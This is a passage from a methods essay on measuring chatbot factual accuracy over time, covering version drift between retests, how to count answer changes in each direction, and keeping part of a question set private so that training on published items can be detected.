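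Vasilyev also found three changes in the services that shifted the scores and left little or no trace on the screen. On six days, for example, Claude Sonnet 5 gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January 2026, and its scores changed on those days too. A tester who ran the whole test on one of those days would have mapped a version that most users didn't get that month.

A model's total score can also stay the same while its individual answers change. In *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026), Gemini classified 7 of 12 maths tasks correctly. Seven weeks later, after an update, it again got 7 right, but not the same 7. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* compared answers given in April 2024 and March 2025 to 12 medical scenarios. Gemini had changed seven answers, Copilot five and ChatGPT four,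 some for the better and some for the worse.

*AI in respiratory care* found no significant change in six chatbots' accuracy over seven days. But in *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice*, only 67.4% of answers got the same accuracy rating after two weeks, though some of the rating changes may have been random.

A retest should therefore repeat the same questions and count the changes in each direction. Suppose a chatbot gets 6 of 40 questions wrong in June and 12 wrong in December, with eight answers changing from right to wrong and two from wrong to right. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time. The error rate has doubled from 15% to 30%, but this cell of the map alone is weak evidence that the chatbot has become worse.

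It also helps to separate fixed facts from those that can change. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues made this distinction in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models* (2025), when they questioned 12 models almost daily before the 2024 US election. If a chatbot starts giving a different county for a farm in a 1963 case, the product has probably changed, because the correct answer is fixed. A new answer about a filing deadline may be correct because the deadline itself may have changed.

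Every map should show the dates of its tests. Testers should repeat the tests when the model's version name changes and shortly before people will rely on the map, such as in the weeks before an election. They should also mix questions from different cells in each day's testing. If they test law on Monday and medicine on Friday, a change in the service on Wednesday will look like a difference between subjects.

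### Holding questions back

Training on published questions, deliberately or accidentally, is especially damaging to a map of niche facts, because learning one fact rarely helps a model answer questions about others. Suppose a cell covers 4,000 facts about county offices, and a model is wrong about 600 of them, or 15%. A tester publishes 40 questions from the cell, and the model gets six wrong. If the developer corrects those six, the map will show an error rate of zero for the cell, but the true rate will have fallen only to 14.85%.

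CARTE's full set is public, so its map is open to this problem. The usual protection is to split each cell at random, publish part of it and keep the rest private. If later models improve much more on the published questions than on the private ones, the published results no longer represent the cell. Artificial Analysis found no such gap on average in AA-Omniscience. In a small test, pooling the cells allows the same comparison. If models initially score the same on both halves, and a later model gets 5 of 100 published questions and 15 of 100 private ones wrong, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

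Only questions about different facts show whether the improvement extends beyond the published questions. Rewording them is a poor substitute, because a model that has learned the fact will usually still answer correctly, and a model that fails may be reacting to the wording, as in *The Wording Effect*.

Outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes, so the tester should ask an independent specialist to review the answer key. The questions also aren't fully secret, because the company receives each one when the tester puts it to the chatbot. One solution is to replace half of the private questions at each retest and publish the replaced ones with their answers, so that outsiders can check them for errors. The remaining half allows a direct comparison with the previous map.
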